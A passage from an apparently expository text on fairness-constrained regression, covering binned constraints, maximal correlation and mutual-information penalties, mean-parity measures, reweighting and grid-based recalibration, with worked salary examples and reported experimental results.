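A kernel method can also target a criterion closer to separation. In *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, Oneto, Donini and Pontil divide the response into K bins and the attribute, if it is continuous, into Q bins. They want people in the same response bin to be equally likely to get a prediction in that bin, whatever their group. This criterion isn't convex, so the method instead requires the groups to have equal average predictions within each response bin, which is a set of linear constraints.

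In the running example, we can bin recorded salaries into 20 to 39, 40 to 59, and 60 or more. Groups A and B have average predictions of 25 and 30 in the lowest bin, and 45 and 60 in the middle one. The highest bin contains nobody from group A, so the constraint has no effect there.

Oneto and colleagues tested the method on the crime data and on the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the chance that a prediction fell in the correct bin. With ten bins and gender as the attribute, adding the constraint to a kernel model raised its average error on the grades from 13.7% to 14.1% and lowered unfairness from 0.12 to 0.06. Neither model used gender as an input, and the researchers chose the parameters of both with fairness in mind. With family income in five bands as the attribute, the error rose from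 15.9% to 17.8% and unfairness fell from 0.16 to 0.04.

Increasing the number of bins from 10 to 20 raised the error on the grades from 14.1% to 22.4% and reduced unfairness only from 0.06 to 0.03. The method's statistical guarantee also weakens with more bins, because it depends on the number of people in each combination of bin and group.

### Computing cost

Kernel regression stores a matrix with a value for every pair of people, and solving the equations takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size. Doubling the sample therefore takes four times the memory and eight times the computing time. The matrix takes about 32 megabytes for 2,000 people and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. This is one reason the experiments use small samples. Wei and colleagues, for example, drew only 2,000 people from each of their larger datasets.

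They suggest low-rank approximation or random projection as remedies. Both replace the kernel's feature list with a short list of m features, so that K ≈ ZZᵀ, where Z has n rows and m columns. The analyst can then use Z in place of X in the linear closed form and solve for only m coefficients. With 100,000 people and 500 features, Z takes 0.4 gigabytes. The approximation restricts which functions the model can fit, but the penalty on the group means remains exact for the model the analyst uses.

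Trees avoid the problem because the correction of Fitzsimons and colleagues stores only one extra number per leaf. A Gaussian kernel on the prediction is harder to speed up because its matrix changes with every step of the search. Each step has to compare all pairs of predictions again unless the analyst approximates that kernel too.

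## Maximal correlation, mutual information and continuous protected attributes

When a protected attribute is continuous, such as age or income, each person may have a different value, so there are no natural groups to compare. Kernel penalties accept such attributes, but their closed form controls only average predictions. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) notes that most measures developed for continuous attributes estimate the statistical dependence between prediction and attribute.

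Cutting the attribute into bands is the obvious shortcut, but it can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a model predicts these salaries, in thousands, for five equally common ages:

| Age | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted salary | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

People under 45 and people over 45 have the same distribution of predictions, so comparing these two bands shows no difference. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between age and prediction is also 0. Narrower bands would reveal the peak, but they contain fewer people, and they put someone aged 39 and someone aged 40 in different groups. *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) proposed maximal correlation partly to avoid such threshold effects.

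### Maximal correlation

The maximal correlation of two variables U and V, also called the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient or HGR, is the largest correlation that anyone can produce by transforming them:

HGR(U, V) = the largest value of Corr(g(U), h(V)) over all functions g and h

where both transformed variables must have finite, positive variance. It runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 only if U and V are independent. With U as the prediction and V as the attribute, 0 therefore means demographic parity. In the age example it is 1. If g leaves the prediction alone and h turns each age into the salary predicted at that age, the two transformed variables are identical.

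*Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) contrasts this with Pearson correlation and HSIC, which it says miss higher-order dependence. HSIC misses it only with simple kernels, such as linear ones.

For two groups there is a simple formula. Code the attribute as S = 0 or 1. Any function of S is then a straight-line function of S, so h has no effect beyond the sign and only g is left to choose. Let q(p) be the probability that someone with prediction p belongs to group 1. Averaging S over people with the same prediction gives q, so

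Cov(g(f(X)), S) = Cov(g(f(X)), q(f(X)))

A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and it reaches that limit when g = q. Dividing by the standard deviations of g(f(X)) and S gives

HGR² = Var(q(f(X))) / Var(S)

In the running example, let group B be group 1. Predictions of 20 and 40 occur only in group A, so q is 0. Predictions of 60 and 80 occur only in group B, so q is 1. Predictions of 30 and 50 each occur once in each group, so q is ½. For four of the eight people, q is ½ away from its average, and for the other four it equals the average, so its variance is ⅛. The variance of S is ¼, so HGR² = ⅛ ÷ ¼ = ½ and HGR ≈ 0.71.

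HGR is still 0.71 after the shift that equalises the means. The predictions 30 and 60 then occur only in group A, 20 and 70 only in group B, and 40 and 50 in both, so q again has a variance of ⅛. If both groups had the predictions 25, 40, 50 and 65, q would be ½ everywhere and HGR would be 0.

### Why raw sample estimates are too high

That calculation works because the running example is a whole population with some tied predictions. If we add 0.1 to every prediction in group B, a change of only 100 in salary, no value occurs in both groups. Each prediction then identifies its group, q is 0 or 1 for everybody, and HGR rises to 1. The same happens to the matched predictions if one group has 25.1, 40.1, 50.1 and 65.1, although those distributions would not normally be considered unfair.

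*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023) points out that a continuous attribute makes this worse. If every person in the sample has a different age in days, h can map each age to the prediction for the one person of that age. The sample correlation is then 1 even if age and prediction are unrelated. More data does not help, because h can fit a larger sample just as easily.

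Every usable estimator therefore restricts or smooths the functions g and h, and the result depends on how. An analyst can test an estimator by randomly shuffling the ages among the people and recomputing the value. Shuffling destroys any real dependence, so any value above zero comes from overfitting.

### An upper bound from estimated densities

Mary and colleagues avoid the search over functions by penalising an upper bound on HGR. The bound uses a theorem by Witsenhausen. For variables with finitely many values, fill a matrix with the entries

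P(u, v) / √(P(u) P(v))

with one row for each prediction u and one column for each attribute value v. The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1, and the second largest is the maximal correlation. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.) The squared entries of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared singular values, so

HGR² ≤ χ² = Σ P(u, v)² / (P(u) P(v)) − 1

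With two groups the matrix has only two singular values, so the bound is exact, and it gives 0.5 in the running example. In the age example χ² is 2 but HGR² is 1, because the matrix has a third singular value that also equals 1. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the definition to several pairs of functions, which correspond to the additional singular values. The bound's looseness matters less for training than it might seem, because χ² is 0 exactly when the variables are independent.

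For continuous variables, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities. Kernel density estimation does this by putting a small bell curve on each data point and adding the curves up. The estimator then evaluates the resulting density on a grid and computes χ². Mary and colleagues can do this on mini-batches, the small random subsets of data used in each step of training a neural network. The penalty is differentiable, so any model trained by gradient descent can use it. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) uses the density-based estimate as one of its fairness metrics, on the ground that it captures every form of dependence between premium and attribute.

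The method gives the same answer every time, but Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, call it particularly opaque. It combines a bound with an approximation, and the grid affects the result in complicated ways. It also never gives the functions g and h explicitly, so an auditor who gets a value of 0.4 can't plot them to see which ages the model favours.

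### Two networks that search for the dependence

*Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) proposes two other approaches. One estimates χ² with a neural network. The other drops the bound and trains one network for g and another for h, in competition with the predictor. Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization*, describe such a training step:

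1. Draw a mini-batch and compute the model's output for each person.
2. Put the outputs through g and the attributes through h, and rescale both results to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Average the products. This is the current estimate of HGR.
4. Change g and h slightly to raise the estimate.
5. Change the predictor slightly to lower its loss plus λ times the estimate.

Earlier adversarial methods use only one extra network, which estimates the attribute from the prediction. This is enough for two groups, because the best estimate is q, and if q is constant, prediction and group are independent. With a continuous attribute, the network can do no better than estimate the average attribute at each prediction, and that average can be constant even when prediction and attribute are dependent. In the age example, people with a prediction of 40 are 25 or 65, those with 50 are 35 or 55, and those with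 60 are 45. The average age is 45 at every prediction, so the network doesn't detect the dependence and the predictor isn't pushed to remove it. The second function h solves this, since it can transform age into distance from 45.

Grari and colleagues prove that the two-network estimate converges to the true HGR as the sample grows, provided the networks are suitably chosen. They tested the method on simulated data with a yes-or-no outcome and a normally distributed attribute s that affects one feature through sin(s). They applied the penalty to an internal layer of the network rather than to the prediction. With no penalty, the maximal correlation between prediction and attribute was 30%, and the network for h had learned the sine curve. With λ = 13, the correlation fell to 4%, but accuracy fell from 79% to 68%.

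In a finite sample, the estimate can be too high or too low. Flexible networks may memorise the data, which inflates the estimate. But any particular g and h give only a lower bound on the population's HGR, so if the two networks train badly, an unfair predictor gets a low value. Gradient training also starts from random weights, so two runs on the same predictions may produce different figures, which would be awkward for an insurer who has to defend one of them to a regulator.

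### Restricting the functions to polynomials

Giuliani and Lombardi restrict g and h to polynomials whose degrees the user chooses. A higher degree never lowers the estimate on a given sample, so the user can raise the degrees until the estimate stops growing. On three standard datasets, they found little improvement beyond a degree of about 3. The fitted coefficients also show the kind of dependence.

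The table applies this to the running example after the shift of the means. With two groups only the degree of g matters.

| Degree of g | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.71 |

The estimate reflects the difference in spread at degree 2 but reaches its full value only at degree 4. An analyst who stopped at degree 3 because the estimate had stopped growing would have missed part of the dependence. When the degree is limited, an estimate of 0 also no longer guarantees independence.

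Their faster version keeps one function linear and transforms only the other, then does the reverse and takes the larger result. Each step is an ordinary least-squares problem, which made the computation nearly a hundred times faster in their timings. In the age example, transforming age with a quadratic and leaving the prediction unchanged already gives 0.96. The shortcut fails only when both variables need transforming at once.

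### Criticisms of the measure itself

Two of the objections that Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi raise would remain even with a better estimator. The first is that correlation ignores scale. If the predicted salaries in the age example were 49, 50, 51, 50 and 49, HGR would still be 1, although the largest difference would be 2 instead of 20. A cap on HGR therefore doesn't limit the size of the disparity. The second is that HGR cannot isolate differences in average predictions. Their example is a response that becomes more spread out as the attribute increases, which they suggest some third, harmless variable might explain. This is a defect if the goal is only mean parity, but demographic parity requires detecting differences in spread too.

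Their alternative, Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI), fits a polynomial in the attribute to the predictions and sums the absolute values of its coefficients, except the constant. With degree 1, the only remaining coefficient is the slope of a regression line, Cov(A, f(X)) / Var(A). For two groups coded 0 and 1, this slope equals the mean gap, so GeDI is 20 in the running example and 0 after the shift. The user can also limit individual coefficients, for instance to allow a linear effect of age but no other.

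At higher degrees the total depends on the units. In the age example, GeDI of degree 2 is 3.9 with age in years, 43 with age in decades, and 0.04 with age in years counted from 45. A value is therefore meaningful only when compared with another in the same units, such as the value for the recorded responses.

Giuliani and colleagues tested constraints on GeDI with five-fold cross-validation on the American crime data, setting the limit at 20% of the linear dependence in the recorded responses. They used race first as a binary attribute and then as the percentage of black residents, with a polynomial of degree 5.

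| Model | Attribute | R², unconstrained | R², constrained | GeDI in training | GeDI on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Binary | 0.63 | 0.52 | 24% | 28% |
| Random forest | Continuous | 0.63 | 0.46 | 24% | 69% |
| Neural network with a penalty | Binary | 0.58 | 0.45 | 10% | 24% |
| Neural network with a penalty | Continuous | 0.58 | 0.45 | 21% | 98% |

With the binary attribute, the models came close to the limit on new communities. With the continuous attribute, they exceeded it several times over, and the held-out figures varied a lot between folds. A degree-5 polynomial has five coefficients to control instead of one, and there are fewer than 2,000 communities. When dependence on a continuous attribute is constrained, some of the improvement will probably disappear on new data.

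### Mutual information from classifiers

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. Like HGR, it is 0 only when the two variables are independent. Computing it directly would require the density of the predictions in each group. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by training a classifier to predict the group from the predictions.

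Let ρ(a | ·) be the classifier's probability for a person's actual group a, given whatever inputs stand after the bar. Let fᵢ and yᵢ be the prediction and response of person i. Each criterion then has a measure that is an average over all n people:

- demographic parity: log [ ρ(aᵢ | fᵢ) / (share of group aᵢ) ]
- separation: log [ ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, fᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ) ]
- sufficiency: log [ ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, fᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | fᵢ) ]

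The separation measure is positive if the prediction helps a classifier identify someone's group even when the classifier already has the true response. Steinberg and colleagues divide each measure by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1.

In the running example, a perfect classifier identifies the group of the four people with untied predictions. It gives their true group a probability of 1 instead of ½, a gain of log₂ 2 = 1 bit each. For the other four, the probability stays at ½ and the gain is 0. The average gain is half a bit out of a possible 1, both before and after the shift of the means.

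A weak classifier underestimates this. After the shift, the group means are equal, so a logistic regression on the prediction alone gives everyone a probability of ½ and measures no dependence. Adding the squared prediction and fitting by least squares gives 0.14 bits, still well below 0.5. An overly flexible classifier overstates violations of demographic parity, as with HGR, but can hide violations of separation. All eight recorded salaries in the running example are different, so a classifier that memorises them identifies everyone's group from the response alone, and adding the prediction does not improve its accuracy.

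The choice of classifier can therefore change which model looks fairer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* ranked 22 models by their distance from demographic parity on three datasets. Plain and ridge-penalised logistic regression produced identical rankings, but these correlated at 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 with those from a polynomial-kernel classifier.

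To use the measure as a penalty, the analyst has to refit the classifier every time the predictions change. Steinberg and colleagues reduce the computation by using a least-squares classifier, which has a closed-form solution that can be differentiated directly. The penalty for demographic parity is the average of log ρ(aᵢ | fᵢ), since the group shares are fixed. The penalty for separation is the average of log ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, fᵢ), and the penalty for sufficiency is the difference between the two.

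Steinberg and colleagues added these penalties to a linear model for the crime data and for the grades of 5,000 law students, with race as the protected attribute, and compared them with the pairwise penalties of Berk and colleagues. On the crime data, the version with quadratic terms in the classifier gave the best trade-off between R² and fairness. The linear version did badly on that data because it estimated the dependence poorly, but it mostly worked for the law students. The group penalty of Berk and colleagues came close at some settings but never reached full parity or separation, and separation got worse again at high penalty weights. Steinberg and colleagues reported no results for sufficiency because the ordinary linear models already satisfied it. The time needed to compute their penalties grows in proportion to the sample size, whereas the time needed to compare all cross-group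 pairs grows with its square.

The method needs an attribute with a limited number of categories, since a classifier cannot predict a continuous one. *FairReweighing* fills this gap with two linear regressions that predict the attribute, one from the response and the prediction, the other from the response alone. (The paper prints the prediction as the second regression's only input, which would measure sufficiency instead of separation.) With normally distributed errors, the average log ratio reduces to

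ln(σ₂ / σ₁)

where σ₁ is the typical error of the first regression and σ₂ that of the second. The measure therefore captures only linear dependence. A salary prediction that peaks in middle age could get a value of 0.

### Reweighting the data for separation

*FairReweighing* also offers a way to improve separation without a penalty. It changes the training data by giving each person with attribute a and response y the weight

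W(a, y) = ρ(a) ρ(y) / ρ(a, y)

where ρ now stands for an estimated density. Suppose half of all people belong to each group and a quarter earn about 60,000, but only 10% of all people both belong to group A and earn that much. Their weight is 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.10 = 1.25. The other 15% belong to group B and get a weight of 0.83. Each group then contributes 12.5% at that salary. After the same correction at every salary, attribute and response are independent in the weighted data, and the analyst fits any regression method that accepts weights.

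The method estimates the densities either by counting neighbours within a fixed radius or by adding up bell curves. It has no penalty weight to tune, but the analyst must choose the radius or the width of the curves.

The paper proves that the resulting model satisfies separation on the training data if the features are independent of the attribute among people with the same response. Under this assumption, any model that uses only those features satisfies separation, with or without weights. In the proof, the weights matter only for a model that also takes the attribute as an input, where they remove the attribute's influence. Real features such as postcode usually carry information about the group beyond what the response reveals, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

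Those experiments used linear regression on 20 random splits, with half the data for testing. For the crime data with racial composition as a percentage, the neighbour-counting version reduced the separation measure from 0.205 to 0.011. If the second regression used the response, the prediction originally cut the error in guessing a community's racial composition by about 19%, and afterwards by 1%. R² fell from 0.63 to 0.53. The demographic parity method of Agarwal and colleagues had a slightly higher R², 0.55, but left the measure at 0.048. For the law students, with race as a binary attribute, the measure fell from 0.028 to 0.009 with almost no change in MSE. The paper acknowledges that none of the competing methods is designed specifically for separation, and the comparison omits the separation penalty of Steinberg and colleagues.

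### Penalising only the variation in average predictions

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* gives up on general dependence and penalises one quantity, which it calls DPVar:

DPVar = Var( E[f(X) | A] )

This is the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute. It is 0 exactly when mean parity holds. For two groups, it is the variance between the groups, which is 100 in the running example. The table compares it with the other measures.

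| Measure | Running example | After the mean shift | Matched distributions | Age example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the best guess of the attribute | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| DPVar | 100 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

DPVar detects the age effect that a network trying to guess age from the predictions misses. Unlike HGR, DPVar depends on the scale of the predictions, and it drops from 56 to 0.56 when they are 49, 50, 51, 50 and 49.

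Training is simpler because only one unknown function is involved, the average prediction h(a) at each attribute value, and ordinary regression can estimate it. Each round has two steps:

1. Regress the current predictions on the attribute to update h.
2. Change the predictor to reduce MSE + α × DPVar, where α is the penalty weight.

The gradient of the penalty is 2α times the average of (h(aᵢ) − μ) · ∂f(xᵢ), where μ is the overall average prediction and ∂f(xᵢ) is the derivative of person i's prediction with respect to the model's parameters. In the age example, μ is 48, so the penalty pushes predictions down for 45-year-olds, whose average is 12 above μ, and up for 25- and 65-year-olds, whose average is 8 below μ. The first solver, FBO, plugs the fitted h into this formula. The second, ITD, differentiates through several updates of h, which takes more time and memory.

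Like every mean-parity criterion, DPVar does not control spread or tails. The paper argues that average parity can be enough for credit scores or salary recommendations, where requiring identical distributions would needlessly reduce accuracy. For a credit score, average parity is enough only if the lender doesn't apply a cut-off.

A simulation tested whether the solvers leave the spread unconstrained. The attribute changes the average of one feature and only the variance of another, so a mean-parity method should discard the first and keep the second. Over ten runs, FBO stayed close to the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range, and ITD did so over a shorter range. Penalties on linear correlation and on closed-form HSIC did not detect the attribute's nonlinear effect on the average.

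The researchers then built a benchmark from 21 public datasets, treating selected numeric features as protected, with 11 runs on each dataset. For three limits on DPVar, they counted how often each method had the lowest test MSE among those that met the limit in validation. ITD won most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the tight and loose limits. At the middle limit, it finished narrowly behind an adapted version of Generalized Demographic Parity, an older method that smooths average predictions over a grid of attribute values. The adaptation was necessary because the original grid has 18 points per attribute, or 3.6 trillion points for ten attributes.

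The advantage mostly disappeared on the crime data, where the protected attribute consisted of ten percentages covering ethnicity, age, foreign birth and English proficiency. FBO, ITD and the much older HSIC penalty had similarly good trade-offs over most of the range. The new solvers had fewer responses to train on because they reserve part of the data for estimating h. The comparison used DPVar to evaluate every method and included no maximal-correlation penalty, so it cannot show how much accuracy an analyst would gain by giving up full demographic parity.

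## Splitting the prediction range into bins and recalibrating

Every estimate of dependence between two continuous variables involves some smoothing, so a penalty based on such an estimate can leave some dependence in place. Restricting the model to a few output values avoids this problem but adds some rounding error. Suppose a salary model may predict only 25, 45 or 65 (thousand). Demographic parity between two groups then requires two equations, one setting the groups' shares of predictions at 25 equal and the other doing the same at 45. The shares at 65 must then match too, because each group's shares sum to one.

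### Rounding while fitting

Agarwal and colleagues scale responses and predictions to between 0 and 1, place N grid points 1/N apart, and round each prediction down to the grid. Moving a threshold between two neighboring grid points does not change which rounded predictions are above it, so parity at the N grid points gives parity at every threshold. The analyst sets a tolerance for each group, which limits how far the share of the group's predictions above any threshold may differ from the share in the whole population.

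If the loss never changes by more than the prediction or the response does (half the squared error qualifies on this scale), the best rounded predictor has a loss at most one grid step, 1/N, above that of the best unrounded predictor with the same tolerances. With 40 grid points, this bound allows the MSE to rise by 0.05, which is more than the total MSE of an ordinary random forest on the American crime data, about 0.02. The actual increase is usually far smaller, because moving a prediction to the middle of its bin changes it by at most 0.0125.

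The grid also turns regression into classification. A rounded prediction is fully described by the thresholds it passes, so its loss is the loss in the lowest bin plus the change in loss at each threshold passed. The table shows this for four people from the running example, using the bins 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80 and squared error measured from the middle of the bin. In the last column, 500 is subtracted from the change in loss at 60 for group A and added to it for group B.

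| Recorded salary | Loss in lowest bin | Cost of passing 40 | Cost of passing 60 | Adjusted cost of passing 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (A) | 144 | −80 | 720 | 220 |
| 48 (A) | 324 | −320 | 480 | −20 |
| 60 (B) | 900 | −800 | 0 | 500 |
| 90 (B) | 3,600 | −2,000 | −1,200 | −700 |

A negative cost means that passing the threshold lowers the total. Before the adjustment, nobody in group A should pass 60. Afterwards, the person in group A who earns 48 and the person in group B who earns 90 should pass, while the other four people have positive costs. The adjustment moves the best-paid person in group A above the threshold first because that reduces accuracy the least.

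The same two-player game used for error caps sets the size of the adjustment, but now each group and threshold has two multipliers, one for each direction of the disparity. With two groups and 40 thresholds, there are 160 multipliers. Each round raises the multipliers where a group's share is outside its tolerance, then refits the model with the new multipliers. All the yes-or-no answers come from applying different thresholds to a single regression function, so anyone who passes the threshold at 60 also passes the one at 40.

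The refit can minimize the total cost exactly or approximately. The exact reduction creates one classification example for each combination of person and threshold, so 1,000 students and 40 grid points give 40,000 rows. A faster heuristic finds the bin with the lowest total cost for each person and uses it as the new response in ordinary least squares. The person who earns 48 would get a target in the top bin. This needs only one row per person, but it minimizes squared distance from the target instead of the total cost. A third version works with other convex losses, such as the logistic loss, and uses two weighted rows per person.

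On 1,000 law students, one refit took 18.9 seconds with the exact reduction and about 3.5 seconds with the heuristics. In practice, even the exact reduction used an approximation, as Agarwal and colleagues replaced the classification error with a convex loss that a solver can handle. The number of refits is a bigger concern in theory, because the guarantee allows a number of rounds that grows roughly as n² when sampling error shrinks like 1/√n.

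The output is again a randomised predictor. With error caps, the analyst could output the average of the models instead, but here averaging can break parity. Suppose each of two models predicts 40 for half of each group and 60 for the other half. In group A, both models predict 60 for the same people. In group B, one model predicts 60 for everyone for whom the other predicts 40, and vice versa. Each model satisfies parity, but the average prediction is 40 for half of group A and 60 for the other half, while it is 50 for everyone in group B.

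### How well refitting works

Agarwal and colleagues used three datasets: incomes of 48,842 adults, grades of 20,649 law students, and crime in 1,994 American communities. They also used random subsamples of 2,000 people from the two larger datasets. In every case they trained on half the data and tested on the other half, with 40 grid points and a range of tolerances.

Disparity fell considerably on all the datasets. The loss hardly rose except on the crime data, where it rose substantially. For grades and crime, the method did better than the linear regression of Johnson and colleagues that removes all correlation with the attribute, as would be expected if the remaining differences are in spread and shape. The heuristics mostly matched the exact reduction, which the researchers could run only on the three small datasets.

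On the income data, where the response is yes or no, an older method for fair classification did slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant on the full dataset. That method enforces parity at only one threshold, so it is a little surprising that it did well at all of them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to their own heuristics. For a continuous response, this study's evidence comes from only two datasets.

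### Recalibrating a model that is already fitted

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression via Plug-in Estimator and Recalibration With Statistical Guarantees*, use a grid without refitting anything. They give each group an offset for each grid value q, and a person in group a with original prediction f(x) gets the grid value that minimises

(f(x) − q)² + offsetₐ(q)

When all offsets are 0, this is ordinary rounding. A positive offset makes a group's predictions less likely to be rounded to a given grid value, and a negative offset makes them more likely to be.

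With two groups, a single number λ(q) determines both offsets at each grid value q. Let s be 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and let pₛ be the group's share of the population. The offset is −sλ(q)/pₛ, so the two groups' offsets have opposite signs. If one group is 10% of the population, its offsets are nine times as large in magnitude as the other group's.

1. Fit any regression method to data with recorded responses.
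2. Take a second sample of people whose features and groups are known but whose responses need not be, and compute their predictions.
3. Choose the numbers λ(q) that minimise Σₛ averageₛ( max over q of [ sλ(q) − pₛ(f(x) − q)² ] ), where averageₛ is the average over group s.
4. For each new person, pick the grid value with the lowest squared distance plus offset.

The function in step 3 is convex. Its slope with respect to λ(q) is the difference between the two groups' shares at q, so the shares match at the minimum, where the slope is zero. The max operation in the function creates kinks, which slow down a numerical search. Chzhen and colleagues therefore replace the max with a smooth approximation controlled by a temperature. On the crime data, a lower temperature gave fairer but less accurate predictions.

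### The running example on a grid

On the grid 25, 45, 65, ordinary rounding puts two people from group A at 25 and two at 45, while group B has one at 25, one at 45 and two at 65. Group A has too many people at 25 and group B has too many at 65, so each group needs a positive offset at that value. Offsets of +400, 0 and −400 for group A and −400, 0 and +400 for group B are enough. The table gives squared distance plus offset.

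| Group and prediction | At 25 | At 45 | At 65 | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 | 425 | 625 | 1,625 | 25 |
| A, 30 | 425 | 225 | 825 | 45 |
| A, 40 | 625 | 25 | 225 | 45 |
| A, 50 | 1,025 | 25 | −175 | 65 |
| B, 30 | −375 | 225 | 1,625 | 25 |
| B, 50 | 225 | 25 | 625 | 45 |
| B, 60 | 825 | 225 | 425 | 45 |
| B, 80 | 2,625 | 1,225 | 625 | 65 |

Both groups now have a quarter of their members at 25, half at 45 and a quarter at 65, so the KS distance is 0. The mean squared change in the predictions is 125. If the original predictions are the true conditional means, the MSE rises by the same amount. Rounding alone would have produced a mean squared change of 50 and left the KS distance at 0.5. Without a grid, full parity is possible with a mean squared change of 112.5, so the grid adds 12.5.

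The offsets prove that the shares of ¼, ½ and ¼, which the analyst did not choose, are the best for this grid. Because the two groups' offsets are opposite, they cancel in the total for any assignment that gives the groups equal shares. Everybody already has the lowest possible sum of distance and offset, so no other such assignment can have a smaller total distance. Other offsets may produce the same assignment without proving that its shares are the best. With 0, 0 and +600 for group B, for example, nobody's new prediction changes, but the two groups' offsets no longer cancel, and their total depends on the shares.

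The coarse grid also removes distinctions within groups. The people in group A with predictions of 30 and 40 now both have 45. That may be harmless for an insurer that already uses a few price bands, but not for an employer who needs a ranking.

### Ties, tolerances and the guarantee

The expected violation of parity is at most a constant times √(grid size / group size in the second sample), however badly the original model predicts. Recalibration can therefore equalise the outputs of a poor model, though its predictions remain poor. The recalibrated model is also deterministic, which a reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the paper, considered more practical than a random draw among models. The reviewer objected, however, that the outputs are discrete, that the method allows no tolerance, and that the guarantee assumes exactly optimal offsets, which a numerical search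 does not produce.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, address the last two. In step 3, the slope is the parity violation. A search that gets close to the minimum value may still stop where the slope is noticeable, so their algorithm reduces the slope directly. They prove that the violation and the excess error shrink roughly like 1/√T, where T is the number of people used for recalibration. Their version also allows tolerances and more than two groups.

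The guarantee also needs continuous predictions. If a decision tree predicts exactly 50 for 300 people in one group, the offsets must send all 300 to the same grid value. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of offsets to categories such as star ratings and adds a little random noise to the scores to break ties. It also allows a tolerance, and a category comfortably within it gets no offset.

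A tolerance at each grid value can allow a much larger KS distance, because small differences add up. With 40 grid values and a tolerance of 0.01 at each, group A's share could exceed group B's by 0.01 at each of the lowest 20, giving a KS distance of 0.2. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by applying the tolerance to the cumulative share above each threshold. An analyst who uses a per-value tolerance should compute the KS distance separately.

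### Recalibration compared with refitting

Chzhen and colleagues compared recalibration with earlier methods on five datasets, using 30 random splits of each. To measure disparity, they divided the range of predictions into equal bins, averaged the difference between the groups' shares across the bins, and took the worst result over different numbers of bins. The figures are therefore not KS distances. The table shows results for random forests with no fairness step, with the refitting method of Agarwal and colleagues, and with recalibration.

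| Data | MSE, none | Disparity | MSE, refitting | Disparity | MSE, recalibration | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.020 | 0.076 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Law students | 0.045 | 0.112 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| Youth survey | 0.055 | 0.092 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.064 | 0.009 |
| Portuguese pupils | 3.62 | 0.223 | 3.91 | 0.035 | 3.95 | 0.027 |
| University students | 1.29 | 0.097 | 1.40 | 0.021 | 1.42 | 0.019 |

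Recalibration always had lower disparity than refitting, but its MSE was higher on four of the five datasets, by 18% for the law students. Neither method is clearly better, because each stopped at a different point on the trade-off between accuracy and disparity. The NeurIPS reviewer raised the same problem and asked for equal tolerances. The researchers also favoured low disparity when selecting settings, choosing the one with the smallest disparity among those with nearly the best accuracy.

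The results also depend on the base model. With linear regression on the crime data, recalibration left a disparity of 0.037, compared with 0.027 for the penalty of Berk and colleagues and 0.024 for the binned constraint of Oneto and colleagues. On the other four datasets, recalibration of the linear model gave the lowest disparity. None of the datasets came with a second sample, so the researchers used the training data both to fit the model and to compute the offsets. The method still worked, although the theory does not cover this reuse of the data.

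### Parity only at chosen thresholds

As a less restrictive alternative to full parity, Charpentier and colleagues require equal shares only at chosen thresholds z₁ to z_M:

P(f(X) ≤ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≤ z) for every group a and every chosen z

A stricter version also fixes the shares in advance, so that P(f(X) ≤ z_m | A = a) equals a given level ℓ_m. With a continuous distribution, a level of 50% at a threshold of 45 means that every group has a median prediction of 45. Because no constraint links the groups, the analyst can recalibrate each one separately. But predictions lose a lot of accuracy when the levels are far from a group's actual distribution. A further variant requires parity throughout an interval and fixes the shares at its two ends.

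As before, the recalibration rule gives each person the grid value with the lowest squared distance plus charges. There is now one charge for each combination of group and chosen threshold, and it applies to every grid value at or below that threshold. Three thresholds and two groups therefore need six charges, however fine the grid is.

Suppose an employer in the running example shortlists everyone with a prediction above 55. At first, the shortlist contains nobody from group A and two people from group B. Now suppose predictions must fall on a grid with steps of 5, and choosing a value of 55 or less adds 200 to the loss for group A and subtracts 200 from the loss for group B.

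- group A: 20, 30, 40, 60
- group B: 30, 50, 55, 80

Each group now has one person on the shortlist. Only two predictions have changed, and the mean squared change is 15.6, an eighth of that needed for full parity on the coarse grid. But the KS distance is still 0.5, because nothing has changed at a threshold of 40.

The correction bunches predictions around the cut-off. With these charges, original predictions of 50 or 55 in group A would become 60, and those of 60 or 65 in group B would become 55. Charpentier and colleagues warn that such shifts can alter rankings near a cut-off and create unexpected incentives.

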